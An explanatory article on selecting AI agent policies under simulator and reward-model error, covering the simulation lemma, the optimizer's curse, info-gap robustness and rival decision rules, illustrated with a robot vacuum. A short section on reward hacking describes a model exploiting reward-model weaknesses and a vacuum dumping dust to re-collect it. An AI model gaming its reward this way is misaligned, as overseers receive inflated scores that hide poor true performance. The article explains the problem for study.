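# Choosing policies for AI agents when the simulator and the reward model may be wrong

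## Why can a policy that scores well in training fail in use?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by letting it act and rewarding good results. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Practice in the real world is slow and sometimes dangerous, so developers often let the agent practise in a simulator, a model of how the environment responds to actions. The result they want (a clean house, a useful answer) is often hard to measure directly, so they use a reward model instead, a written or learned function that scores the agent's behaviour. The simulator and the reward model both differ from the real task, usually by an unknown amount, and some policies score very well in training only because of these differences.

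### The Markov decision process

Researchers usually model such problems as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the *state* is everything now that affects what happens next, which here means the robot's position, its battery charge and where the dirt is. The *actions* are the moves the robot can make. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that, once those two are known, earlier history doesn't change these probabilities. The *reward* is a number for each step, here between 0 and 1, based on the dirt the robot picks up. The *discount factor*, g, is a number a little below 1 that shrinks later rewards. With g = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

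A policy's *return* is the sum of its discounted rewards, and its *value* is its average return. If the reward at each step is at most 1 and the discount factor is g, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − g), which is 100 when g = 0.99.

A policy's value can also be written in terms of its *occupancy measure*, which records how often the policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the value as the occupancy of each pair times its reward, summed over all pairs. An error in a model therefore affects a policy's score only if the policy visits pairs where the model is wrong. A new policy has a different occupancy measure, so errors that didn't affect the old policy's score may greatly affect the new one's.

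The same framework applies to language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt as the state and the response as the action. Many training methods handle each prompt separately, so there are no transitions to simulate and, of the two models, only the reward model can be wrong.

### Two kinds of error, in two places

Suppose the vacuum's developers take 50 measurements of how far its wheels slip on carpet. Their average will be slightly off by chance, which is called random estimation error, and another 5,000 measurements would bring it closer to the true value. But if their simulator has only flat floors, more measurements on flat floors won't add stairs to it. This is misspecification, an error in the form of the model, and more data of the same kind may not remove it.

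Either kind of error can occur in the simulator, which then predicts the wrong outcome, or in the reward model, which then misjudges how good the outcome is. For a chatbot's reward model, annotators compare two responses to a prompt, and developers fit a score to their choices. As Liu and colleagues explain, the standard formula makes the probability that an annotator prefers one response depend only on the difference between the two scores. More comparisons reduce the noise in those scores. But if two groups of annotators want different things, a single score cannot represent both groups' preferences, however many comparisons the developers collect.

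### How small errors add up

The simulation lemma is the classic bound on how much a slightly wrong simulator can distort a policy's value. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces it to work on exploration from 2002. The lemma measures the simulator's error in a single step by total variation, the largest difference between any event's probability in the simulator and its probability in reality. Here, e denotes the largest total variation over all states and actions.

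The argument runs as follows. In one step the simulator puts at most e of the probability on the wrong next states. The worst mistake of that size swaps states worth nothing for states worth the maximum, 1/(1 − g), so it shifts the expected return by at most e/(1 − g). The next state is one step away, which brings in a factor of g. The same mistake can then recur at every later step, and the discounted recurrences add up to another factor of 1/(1 − g). The value error is therefore at most

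g·e / (1 − g)².

With g = 0.99 and e = 0.001, that is 9.9 out of a possible 100. If a simulator assigns one thousandth of the probability to the wrong outcomes at each step, a policy's score can be off by about a tenth of the scale.

Reward errors accumulate more slowly than transition errors because a wrong reward miscounts only one step, while a wrong transition leaves the robot in the wrong place for all the steps after it. If the simulator is perfect and the reward model is off by at most 0.001 at every step, the value error is at most 0.001/(1 − g), or 0.1 out of 100. This bound offers little assurance in practice, since a learned reward model isn't guaranteed to be within 0.001 of the truth everywhere.

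The lemma overcounts the error. Its proof adds a fresh e of misplaced probability at every step, so after enough steps the total exceeds 1. With e = 0.01, the formula already gives an error of 99 on a scale of 100. Lobel and Parr track how much the simulated and real state distributions still overlap, so their bound cannot exceed the maximum possible value. It is about 9.0 in the first example and about 50 in the second. The bound cannot be tightened without further assumptions, because they also give a pair of two-state problems that reaches it exactly. In a vacuum-cleaner version of that pair, the simulated robot earns 1 per step forever. The real robot also earns 1 per step, but at each step it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling down the stairs, after which it earns nothing. The simulator gives a value of 100, while the true value is about 91.

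These figures are for one fixed policy. The loss can be up to twice as large, about 18 out of 100, when a developer trains the best policy for the simulator and compares it with the policy that would have been best in reality. This is because the simulator's score may be 9 too high for the first policy and 9 too low for the second.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

A bound on the errors in the simulator and reward model only limits the harm they can do. Training searches for the policy with the highest score, and a score can be high because the policy is good or because the errors happen to favor it. Overestimates and underestimates might well cancel for a policy picked at random, but this search favors policies whose scores are overestimated.

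When each option's estimated value is right on average, the highest estimate still tends to be too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis, and Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The proof compares the chosen option, which has the highest estimate, with the option that is truly best. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. The truly best option's overestimate averages zero, so the chosen option's must average zero or more, and in any realistic case more.

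The size of the overestimate depends on how many options are compared. If all the options have the same true value and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest-scoring of three is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the highest-scoring of ten by 1.54. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives about 3.2 for 1,000 policies and about 4.9 for a million. The overestimate grows slowly, but a training run can compare a huge number of policies without anyone counting them.

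The effect is smaller when the options differ a lot in true value, because luck is then less likely to decide which one wins. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty numbers in the original paper, and this pattern still held. The effect is also smaller when the errors rise and fall together, as they partly will for policies that share a simulator, because an error that inflates every score equally doesn't change which policy wins.

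The curse shows up in current AI systems. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, four rewrites at a time, and kept a rewrite whenever it scored better on a small set of test items. They then compared the final score on those items with accuracy on 600 items not used for selection. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items, but only 1 to 5 points too high with 256. Random error should shrink in this way, so a larger test set reduces the inflation here. It is less clear whether a larger set also leads to better instructions, because the true gains grew with the number of items on question classification but not on grade-school mathematics.

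### Why average accuracy is not enough

Misspecification is harder to deal with. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example with no noise and unlimited data. A decision-maker chooses a treatment level between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line to a peak just short of 1, then drops to zero at 1. If the peak is 100, at a treatment level of 0.99, an analyst who fits a straight line through the origin gets a slope of 99.5. The line fits closely almost everywhere, with a root-mean-square error of about 6 points. But it is highest at 1, so the analyst chooses 1, expecting an outcome of 99.5, and gets zero. Treatment levels chosen at random would have earned 50 on average.

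Moving the peak closer to 1 makes the average error arbitrarily small, but the chosen treatment is still worth zero. Splitting the data in two and using one half to check the other doesn't help either, because both halves yield the same line. Bastani and colleagues admit that the example is contrived, but they argue that realistic problems are if anything worse, because a model with many inputs has many more places where a large error can go unnoticed.

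Their second test is closer to practice. Several countries use statistical models to assign refugees to cities where they are likely to find work, and published evaluations had estimated gains in employment of 22% to 75%. Bastani and colleagues built artificial data that closely resemble one such programme, except that no assignment could beat a random one. The published method still gave an estimated gain of about 60%, so it would have produced a similar figure whether or not the real programme worked. The real programmes may still work. After seeing the critique, one of the original teams produced new estimates that do not rely on a predictive model, and Bastani and colleagues accept that these establish a gain. They also reviewed 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* and found that 53 judged a policy with a predictive model, and 35 of those used the same model that had produced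 the policy.

Average error is normally measured over the situations in the training data, but a newly optimised policy reaches other situations. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) contains a version of the simulation lemma in which the one-step error is averaged over the policy's occupancy measure, that is, over the states and actions the policy visits in the simulator. Accuracy on the training data limits this average only if the data have good *coverage*, meaning that they include the states and actions the new policy visits. Dann and colleagues show that if the policy visits no state-action pair more than κ times as often as it appears in the data, the average error over the pairs the policy visits is at most κ times the average error on the data.

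If one step in a thousand in the vacuum's training data takes place at the top of the staircase, and the simulator is completely wrong there but perfect everywhere else, its average error on that data is only 0.001. But for a policy that spends a tenth of its time at the top of the staircase, the simulator's average error is 0.1. At that level, the classic bound is far above 100 and guarantees nothing.

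Average accuracy can also mislead in the other direction. Dann and colleagues imagine a robot in a room where a television shows static. A simulator that doesn't model the static predicts the scene badly but may still give every policy its correct value. If a simulator uses its capacity to model the static, it may get the robot's own movements wrong.

Researchers trained simulators for four standard control tasks, then trained policies only inside those simulators. When the simulator was fitted for predictive accuracy, the policies failed to achieve anything meaningful in three of the four tasks. When it was trained to resist exploitation, they did nearly as well as possible in all four, so the tasks were learnable. The two simulators also learned from data collected in different ways, so the result is weak evidence about whether the training method or the data made the difference. The policies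 were also tested on a computer benchmark, not in the real world. Still, the result is decent evidence that a simulator can predict well on its own data and be a bad place to train policies.

### Reward hacking and the choice it forces

The same thing happens with rewards. The agent trains on one score, the proxy reward, but its designers care about another, the true reward, which they don't observe. Liu and colleagues warn that a language model in training may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model without getting any better. If the vacuum's proxy reward counts dust entering the bin, a policy that empties the bin onto the carpet and sucks the dust up again will score very well.

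Reward hacking here means gaining proxy reward while true reward falls below that of a reference policy. The reference policy is the known policy whose behaviour supplied the data for checking the model. Reward hacking is a stronger condition than being overrated. When 1,000 policies are equally good, the one that scores highest is overrated, but choosing it does no harm because any other choice would have done as well. In the example with the treatment level of 1, however, the optimised choice earned zero and the random one 50, so the developer would have done better not to optimise.

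Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy, which starts from a prior belief about how good the options are likely to be and pulls each estimate towards it, pulling noisier estimates more strongly. When the prior and the noise model are right, the expected disappointment disappears. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply those probabilities, and it is hard to see where they would come from for a misspecified simulator. He proposes info-gap robustness instead, which needs no probabilities and ranks options by how much error they can tolerate.

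A developer may have two policies for a robot vacuum. One is fast, passes close to the stairs, and has the higher score. The other is slower and keeps away from the stairs. The developer must then choose between the policy with the best estimated score and one whose return stays acceptable if the estimates are wrong.

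## What is info-gap robustness, and how does it rank policies?

The developer ranks the two policies by info-gap robustness, which is how wrong the simulator would have to be before a policy's return became unacceptable. Yakov Ben-Haim, a mechanical engineer at the Technion in Israel, first used this idea to judge the reliability of structures and machines, and later turned it into a general theory of decisions (Technion, *Info-gap Theory of Decision*). An info-gap is the difference between what people know and what they would need to know to decide reliably. In *Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps*, Ben-Haim (2016) accepts that anyone whose models are basically correct doesn't need the theory.

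### The three ingredients

An info-gap analysis needs a system model, a requirement and a family of uncertainty sets. *Info-Gap Economics* (Ben-Haim, 2008) describes the system model as giving the outcome of each decision for each way the uncertain facts might turn out. For the vacuum, this is the simulator, which takes a policy and a figure for how far the wheels slip on carpet, and produces a return. The requirement is the lowest return the developer will accept. The uncertainty sets contain the slip figures that might be true, grouped by their distance from the best estimate, the nominal model.

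*Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* (Harp and Vesselinov, 2018) applies the same scheme to a chemical spill above a drinking-water aquifer, based on a real site at Los Alamos. The system model predicts how the chemical spreads through the groundwater. The requirement is to keep its concentration within the legal limit, and the decision is how much of it to remove from the soil. How fast the remaining chemical will reach the aquifer is uncertain because it depends on future rain and snowmelt, which are hard to predict from past records.

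Let U(h) be the set of models within error radius h of the nominal model. Ben-Haim places two conditions, or axioms, on these sets:

- *Contraction:* U(0) contains the nominal model and nothing else.
- *Nesting:* if h is smaller than k, every model in U(h) is also in U(k).

*Set-Models of Information-Gap Uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 1999) had two further axioms. Moving the nominal model had to move the whole set without changing its shape, and doubling the radius had to double every deviation. Ben-Haim's later work keeps only contraction and nesting, which makes the theory easier to apply to probabilities, since repeatedly doubling a deviation would eventually push a probability below 0 or above 1.

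The radius has no upper limit unless the uncertain quantity has one by definition, as a probability does. In the 1999 paper's example, an engineer is deciding how stiff to make a building. The family of possible earthquakes includes earthquakes of every severity, so the engineer can't design for the worst one, but can still look for the stiffness that lets the building withstand the widest range of departures from the expected earthquake.

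### The definition and two consequences

For a given policy, let W(h) be the worst-case return at radius h, which is the policy's lowest return under any model in U(h). If the developer requires a return of at least R, the policy's info-gap robustness is

robustness(R) = the largest h for which W(h) ≥ R.

If there is no largest h, the robustness is the least upper bound instead. If the policy misses the requirement even under the nominal model, its robustness is zero by convention.

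*Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), a critical series, describes robustness geometrically. Each possible model is a point on a map, and the policy is acceptable in some region of the map. The policy's robustness is the radius of the largest circle centered on the nominal model that fits inside that region. The critic objects that this measure is local, since it depends only on what happens around the nominal model.

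A stricter requirement never raises robustness. Suppose the developer raises the requirement from 65 to 70. If the worst-case return at some radius is at least 70, it is also at least 65, so the largest radius that meets the new requirement can't be greater than the largest that met the old one. Ben-Haim calls this the trade-off between performance and robustness.

This proof doesn't use nesting, but nesting makes a single number a fair summary. As the radius grows, the set only gains models, so W(h) can only fall or stay level. A policy that is acceptable at one radius is therefore acceptable at every smaller radius.

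The other consequence, which Ben-Haim calls zeroing, is that a policy's predicted return has zero robustness if arbitrarily small model errors could lower the return. By contraction, W(0) is the predicted return. If every radius above zero includes a model under which the policy does worse, W(h) is below W(0) for every h above zero, so a requirement equal to the predicted return is met only at radius zero. Ben-Haim concludes that predicted outcomes are a poor basis for choosing between designs when the models may be badly wrong.

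Zeroing fails when small errors can't lower the policy's return. For example, if carpet slip is the only uncertain parameter, a policy that never drives on carpet gets its predicted return at every radius.

### Policies A and B

Suppose the fast vacuum policy, A, returns 100 − 40u and the slow one, B, returns 80 − 10u, in arbitrary units. Here u is the fraction by which the wheels slip further than the simulator predicts, so u = 0.5 means they slip 50% further. More slip lowers both returns, so the worst model within radius h has u = h. Setting each return equal to the requirement R and solving for h gives a robustness of (100 − R)/40 for A and (80 − R)/10 for B, or zero where the result is negative.

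| Requirement | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | More robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.25 | 3 | B |
| 65 | 0.875 | 1.5 | B |
| 73.3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Equal |
| 78 | 0.55 | 0.2 | A |
| 85 | 0.375 | 0 (fails even without error) | A |

A developer who needs a return of 65 should choose B, which is acceptable until the wheels slip 150% further than predicted, while A is acceptable only up to 87.5%. A developer who needs 85 should choose A, which tolerates an error of 37.5%, because B would miss that requirement even if the simulator were perfect. The preferred policy changes where the curves cross, at a requirement of 73.3 and a radius of 0.67. Ben-Haim calls this a preference reversal. A developer who chose the highest predicted return would pick A whatever the requirement.

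The curves cross because each extra unit of radius lowers A's guaranteed return by 40 points and B's by only 10. Ben-Haim proves that two straight-line curves like these cross at a positive radius exactly when the option with the better prediction is also more sensitive to error. If A had the better prediction and were less sensitive, it would be more robust than B at every requirement that either policy could meet.

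The choice therefore depends heavily on the requirement, which has to come from outside the theory. In Harp and Vesselinov's case, the law sets it. A vacuum developer may have no such figure and be unable to decide between 70, which would lead them to choose B, and 75, which would lead them to choose A.

### The innovation dilemma

Ben-Haim calls this kind of choice an innovation dilemma. A new option is predicted to give better results than the standard one, but people understand it less well, so it may have hidden weaknesses. In an example from his 2016 paper, an engineer drills a hole in a metal plate. Stress concentrates at the edge of the hole, and the engineer wants to keep it below some multiple of the stress elsewhere. An unpolished hole is predicted to be a perfect circle with a multiple of 2.0, but drilling may leave blemishes that raise the multiple a lot. Polishing removes the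 blemishes but leaves the hole slightly off-round, with a predicted multiple of 2.9.

The two robustness curves cross at 3.3. The unpolished hole is more robust if the limit on the multiple is below 3.3, and the polished hole is more robust if the engineer can accept a higher limit. This dilemma arises whenever the option with the better prediction is also the more uncertain one. That option doesn't have to be novel, since leaving a hole unpolished is not very innovative.

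In *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, Ben-Haim (2020) uses the same reversal to explain a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn holds 49 white balls and 51 black. Another holds 100 black and white balls in unknown proportions. When a black ball wins the prize, most people draw from the first urn, which suggests they expect fewer than 51 black balls in the second, and so more than 49 white. But most people still draw from the first urn when a white ball wins.

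Ben-Haim's explanation is that people allow for a larger error in the unknown urn. Suppose they guess that it holds 50 white balls, and their uncertainty about it grows twice as fast as about the known urn. When white wins, the unknown urn has the better predicted chance, 50% against 49%. The curves cross at a radius of only about 0.02, so anyone who wants to allow for more than a 2% error will draw from the known urn.

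That account depends on the factor of two, which is an assumption, and the metal plate example has the same weakness. The two holes have separate uncertainty sets, and someone had to choose how fast each one grows. If the unpolished hole's set had grown half as fast, its robustness would have doubled at every requirement and the curves would have crossed at a different point. The comparison of A and B avoids this problem because the same slip error applies to both. A developer who gave a new policy a wider set just because it was new would be building caution into the ranking by assumption. In *Info-Gap Theory*, Ben-Haim (2025) himself calls the resolution of an innovation dilemma "never unambiguous".

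### Opportuneness

Model errors can also work in a policy's favour. Opportuneness is the smallest radius at which at least one model in the set gives the policy a windfall, meaning a hoped-for return above the predicted one. Smaller values are better because a smaller favourable error is enough. Suppose less slip helps each policy at the same rate as more slip hurts it. A then reaches a return of 110 if the wheels slip 25% less than predicted, while B never does, because it returns only 90 even with no slip. So B is more robust at a requirement of 65, but A is more opportune for a windfall of 110. Harp and Vesselinov note that the two measures may agree or conflict, depending on the problem. Opportuneness doesn't guarantee a windfall, since only one model in the set has to produce it, and Ben-Haim notes that most analyses use requirements rather than windfalls.

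### What the radius means

A robustness of 1.5 is a radius, not a probability, so it doesn't make B nearly twice as likely to succeed as A. Ben-Haim proved in 1999 that, for most common families of sets, no general formula turns a radius into a probability. Suppose the probability of a set depended only on its radius. Take n non-overlapping sets of equal radius around different nominal models. Their probabilities are equal and total at most 1, so each is at most 1/n. Since n can be arbitrarily large, each probability must be zero. But as the radius grows, the sets eventually include every model, so their probability should approach 1, which is a contradiction.

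The proof shows that no conversion works for every nominal model. A developer with one nominal model and good records of how wrong earlier simulators were could still estimate the chance that the truth lies within a given radius. Under extra assumptions, the more robust option is also more likely to succeed.

It is also hard to know what counts as a large radius. Ben-Haim suggests comparing it with something familiar, such as the largest error that would make sense. Suppose a decision depends on whether a probability is above one half, and the best estimate is 0.6. An error of 0.1 is enough to reverse the decision, and the largest possible error is 0.6, so the decision is fragile. Wheel slip has no such maximum, so a developer would have to compare the radius with errors in earlier slip figures, if anyone had measured them.

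### Computing robustness for any policy

Most policies have no simple robustness formula like those for A and B, but a computer can find their robustness with one search inside another. For a fixed radius h, the inner search finds the model in U(h) under which the policy does worst, which gives W(h). The outer search finds the largest h at which W(h) still meets the requirement.

The outer search can use bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval. For A at a requirement of 65, radius 0 passes with a worst-case return of 100 and radius 1 fails with 60, so the answer lies between them. The midpoint, 0.5, passes with 80, and the next midpoint, 0.75, passes with 70. The third, 0.875, gives exactly 65, so it is the answer. Bisection rarely lands on the exact answer in other cases, but ten halvings shrink an interval of length 1 to about 0.001. Nesting makes bisection reliable, because once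 a radius fails, every larger one fails too. If the developer doesn't know a failing radius to start from, repeatedly doubling the radius will usually find one.

Ben-Haim points out that a graph of W(h) against h is the robustness curve with its axes swapped. A developer who isn't sure of the requirement can therefore compute W(h) at a range of radii and read off the robustness for every requirement. An engineering study quoted in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) similarly uses an optimiser to search for the worst model at each level of uncertainty.

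The inner search is the hard part because a simulator may have thousands of uncertain parameters, and testing a single model may take many simulated runs. If the search misses the worst model, its value for W(h) is too high and the policy seems more robust than it is. Bisection can't correct this error because it uses the search's values for W(h) without checking them.

### The shape of the set is an assumption

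When several quantities are uncertain, the developer must also decide which errors can occur together. With each error scaled, an interval set lets every parameter be wrong by up to h, regardless of the other errors. An ellipsoid set limits the sum of the squared scaled errors to h², so if one error reaches h, the others must be zero.

This difference can change which policy is more robust. Suppose wheel slip and battery drain are both uncertain. Policies C and D both have a predicted return of 100, and the required return is 70. C loses 30 points per unit of error in slip and another 30 per unit of error in battery drain. D loses 50 points per unit of error in slip and is unaffected by battery drain.

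| Shape of set | Largest loss for C | Largest loss for D | Robustness of C | Robustness of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 60h | 50h | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Ellipsoid | about 42h | 50h | 0.71 | 0.6 |

D is more robust with the interval and C with the ellipsoid. The figures follow from formulas in Ben-Haim's 2008 paper, which add up the sensitivities for an interval and take the square root of the sum of their squares for an ellipsoid. The difference grows with the number of parameters. If 100 of them matter equally, the interval gives a tenth of the robustness that the ellipsoid does. An interval is safer if one cause could push many errors to their limits together, as a worn wheel might increase both slip and battery drain. An ellipsoid can allow for this too, but only if the developer knows enough about how the errors are related to tilt it correctly.

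An envelope set suits a quantity that varies from place to place, such as slip in different rooms. The developer draws a band around the nominal values, wide where data are scarce and narrow where they are plentiful, and the radius multiplies the band's width. If the band has zero width in some room, no radius allows for an error there. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on Info-Gap Uncertainty*, also describes sets that limit how fast an error can change, and sets that limit the total squared error over time. Harp and Vesselinov chose a limit on total squared error because it allows for one extreme surge of the chemical as well as many small ones. Ben-Haim generally advises using the smallest family of sets consistent with what is known, though someone must still judge what is known.

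Some shapes include impossible models. At a radius of 1.5, for example, an interval around the slip figure includes negative slip. This doesn't affect the robustness of A and B, because their worst case is at the high end of the interval, but it could distort results in other problems. *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) proposes a set for quantities that can only be positive.

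Other shapes leave out models that matter. One of Ben-Haim's sets lets each probability change by a fraction h of its nominal value, so if the simulator gives a fall down the stairs a probability of zero, it stays at zero at every radius. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) describes another common kind of set, which includes every distribution within a given divergence, a measure of difference, from the nominal one. A set of this kind that uses the popular Kullback–Leibler divergence also keeps the fall at zero. One that uses total variation doesn't, because a radius of 0.01 lets up to 1% of the probability move to any outcome, including a fall.

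Ben-Haim uses an example from John Maynard Keynes to argue against treating ignorance as equal probabilities, because the result can depend on how a quantity is expressed. Suppose a material's density is between 1 and 3 grams per cubic centimetre. If all densities in that range are equally likely, the chance that the density is at least 1.5 is three quarters. But one gram of the material then has a volume between a third of a cubic centimetre and one, and if all those volumes are equally likely instead, the chance that the density is at least 1.5 is only a half.

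Info-gap sets have a similar problem, because the ranking can depend on how the uncertain quantity is measured. Suppose the best estimate of the density is 2, one design fails if it exceeds 3.2, and another fails if it drops below 1. The first design tolerates a 60% error in density and the second 50%. But the first tolerates a 37.5% error in the volume of one gram and the second 100%, so the ranking reverses. More slip hurts both A and B, so measuring slip differently would change their radii but not which is larger.

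Widening the radius also can't add the missing stairs to a simulator that models only flat floors. If the sets vary only the slip figure, B's robustness of 1.5 is no evidence about how either policy behaves near the stairs.

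## How do other decision rules rank the same policies?

Info-gap robustness depends on a requirement, so a developer who can't name one needs another rule to choose between policies A and B. Decision theorists have proposed several, each of which needs different information in advance. To compare them, suppose the wheels slip between 0% and 100% further than the simulator predicts, so the error u lies between 0 and 1. Policy A, which returns 100 − 40u, then earns between 60 and 100. Policy B, which returns 80 − 10u, earns between 70 and 80.

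### Maximin

Maximin picks the policy with the highest worst-case return, which is B, with 70 against A's 60. The rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. His *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) uses losses instead of returns, so his version minimises the largest expected loss. He compared the problem to a game against an opponent whose gain is the decision-maker's loss, and he thought the rule generally reasonable when the probabilities are unknown.

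The developer must still say how large the errors can be. If the wheels can slip at most 50% further than predicted, A's worst case is 80 and B's is 75, so maximin picks A. Maximin switches to B once the largest possible error exceeds two thirds, however unlikely an error that large is. The statistician Leonard Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" in 1951 (Saghafian, 2021, *Ambiguous Dynamic Treatment Regimes*).

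### Maxmin expected utility

A prior is a probability distribution over the possible errors. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, let the decision-maker use a set of priors. The decision-maker finds each option's minimum expected utility across the set, then picks the option whose minimum is highest. Utility measures how much the decision-maker values an outcome, and for the vacuum it can be the return.

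The returns of A and B are linear in the error, so their expected returns under each prior depend only on the average error. If the developer is sure that this average lies between 0.3 and 0.6, A's expected return is at least 76 and B's is at least 74, so the rule picks A. If the average could be as high as 0.8, these minimums fall to 68 and 72, and the rule picks B. The rule is equivalent to maximizing expected value when the set contains only one prior, and to maximin when it contains every possible prior, because one of those priors puts all its probability on the worst error.

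Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences fit this rule exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Three are standard: the person ranks all the options consistently, the ranking has no sudden jumps, and an option that is at least as good in every state ranks at least as high. The fourth, certainty-independence, requires that mixing each of two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the person prefers.

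The fifth, uncertainty aversion, requires that someone who is indifferent between two options finds a random mixture of them at least as good. Suppose one policy returns 100 on wool carpet and 0 on nylon, and another does the reverse. Choosing between them by coin toss gives an expected return of 50 on either carpet, which protects a developer who doesn't know which carpet to expect. The theorem derives the set of priors from preferences the person already has, so an undecided developer can't use it to choose priors.

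### Minimax regret

Savage introduced minimax regret in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). A policy's regret under a model is how much less it earns than the best available policy for that model. The rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A's largest regret is 10, which occurs when the error is 1 and A earns 60 while B earns 70. B's largest regret is 20, which occurs when there is no error and B earns 80 while A earns 100. Minimax regret therefore picks A, whereas maximin picks B.

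If the error can reach a larger value h, A's largest regret is 30h − 20, while B's stays at 20. The two are equal at h = 4/3, so the rule switches to B once the wheels might slip more than 133% further than predicted.

Favourable errors also affect minimax regret, though they don't affect maximin in this example. If the wheels might not slip at all, A could earn 140 and B only 90. B's largest regret is then 50, and the switch doesn't come until 233%. A developer who uses minimax regret therefore has to set both ends of the range carefully.

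Adding a policy that nobody would pick can also change the choice. Suppose the developer adds policy E, designed for slippery carpet, which returns 50 + 40u. At an error of 1, E earns 90, so A's largest regret rises to 30, while B's stays at 20 and E's is 50. The rule now picks B instead of A, even though A and B haven't changed and E ranks last.

### Hurwicz's rule and expected value

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. With a weight of w on the worst case, A scores 100 − 40w and B scores 80 − 10w, so the rule picks A if w is below two thirds. When w is 1, the rule is the same as maximin. The weight describes the decision-maker's pessimism, so evidence about wheel slip can't determine it.

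Saghafian applies the rule to drug treatment after organ transplants, where several causal models might be right, and suggests using a questionnaire to find each doctor's weight. In simulated tests, the loss compared with knowing the true model was smallest at a middle weight, and the two extremes were almost never the most robust. But the loss was below 0.6% at every weight, so this isn't strong evidence against maximin. A developer couldn't repeat the comparison on a real task without knowing the true model.

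Ranking policies by expected value requires a prior over the error. If all errors between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average error is 0.5, and A wins with an expected return of 80 against 75. Only the average error under the prior matters in this example, and A wins whenever it is below two thirds.

| Rule | What the developer must supply | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | The range of errors | 60 | 70 | B |
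| Maxmin expected utility | A set of priors (average error from 0.3 to 0.8) | 68 | 72 | B |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | The range of errors and the full list of policies | 10 | 20 | A |
| Hurwicz's rule | The range of errors and a weight (one half) | 80 | 75 | A |
| Expected value | A prior (all errors equally likely) | 80 | 75 | A |
| Info-gap robustness | A requirement (65) and a family of uncertainty sets | 0.875 | 1.5 | B |

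Info-gap robustness can be used without specifying a largest error, but it ranks A above B once the requirement exceeds 73.3. Developers who know their requirement better than the range of errors have a practical reason to use this rule.

### The case for robust satisficing

Info-gap theory is one version of robust satisficing, the norm of choosing the option whose result stays good enough over the widest range of possibilities. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) assesses this norm from a philosophical perspective, mainly as it appears in Robust Decision Making, a method from the research organisation RAND. Analysts run a computer model under many combinations of assumptions and look for a plan that does reasonably well in most of them.

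One of their examples is a 2000 study by Robalino and Lempert, which compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, and a combination of the two. Robalino and Lempert searched for a representative set of futures and settled on 1,611 combinations of parameter values. They found that the combination could beat the tax alone under certain conditions, for example if people's preferences varied and people could learn about a new technology by adopting it.

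The main argument for robustness is that the best plan under one's best guess may be disastrous under other guesses the evidence doesn't rule out. Mogensen and Thorstad think this also counts against maxmin expected utility and Hurwicz's rule, which use only extreme cases. Suppose two vacuum policies both return 100 with no error and 60 with an error of 1. The first stays above 90 until the error reaches 0.9, while the second drops to about 60 as soon as the error passes 0.1. Maximin and Hurwicz's rule rank them equally. If the second policy earned 61 in the worst case, both rules would rank it higher, unless Hurwicz's rule gave the worst case no weight. With a requirement of 70, robust satisficing clearly ranks the first higher.

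### Does it rely on hidden probabilities?

A developer who uses a phrase like "most of the possible futures" needs a way to measure how many futures there are. If the developer gives equal weight to equal ranges of error, A meets a requirement of 65 in 87.5% of cases and B meets it in all of them. These figures equal the chances of success under a uniform prior, so the developer seems to have assumed the probabilities that the method was meant to avoid.

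A developer might try to avoid this problem by counting probability distributions instead of errors. Savage's answer was that uncertainty about a probability averages out to an ordinary probability. If the developer thinks the chance of a fall down the stairs is equally likely to be 2% or 4%, the overall chance of a fall is 3%.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply. Someone with poor evidence may have an imprecise belief, which a set of distributions describes as a whole. No single distribution in the set is then the correct one, so a measure of how many distributions favour an option isn't the probability that the correct one is among them. They aren't sure the reply succeeds, and they think it is harder to defend when the measure counts states of the world, because exactly one state is true. The wheels have one actual slip figure, so the reply is harder to defend for a developer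 who counts slip errors.

Info-gap robustness avoids this objection because it finds the nearest model in which the policy fails, without counting the models in between. But it needs a measure of distance, and the choice of measure can change the ranking.

### Why settle for good enough?

Even if robustness is desirable, a developer could look for the policy that is *best* under the widest range of models. Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "satisficing", favored it because someone who examines options one at a time can save effort by stopping at the first acceptable one. But Mogensen and Thorstad point out that this reason doesn't apply when all the options are already available to compare, as A and B are.

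They suggest a different reason, based on treating each possible model as a voter and the policies as candidates. Plurality voting, where each model votes only for the policy it ranks highest, corresponds to a rule that Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s. Approval voting, where each model votes for every policy that meets the requirement under that model, corresponds to robust satisficing.

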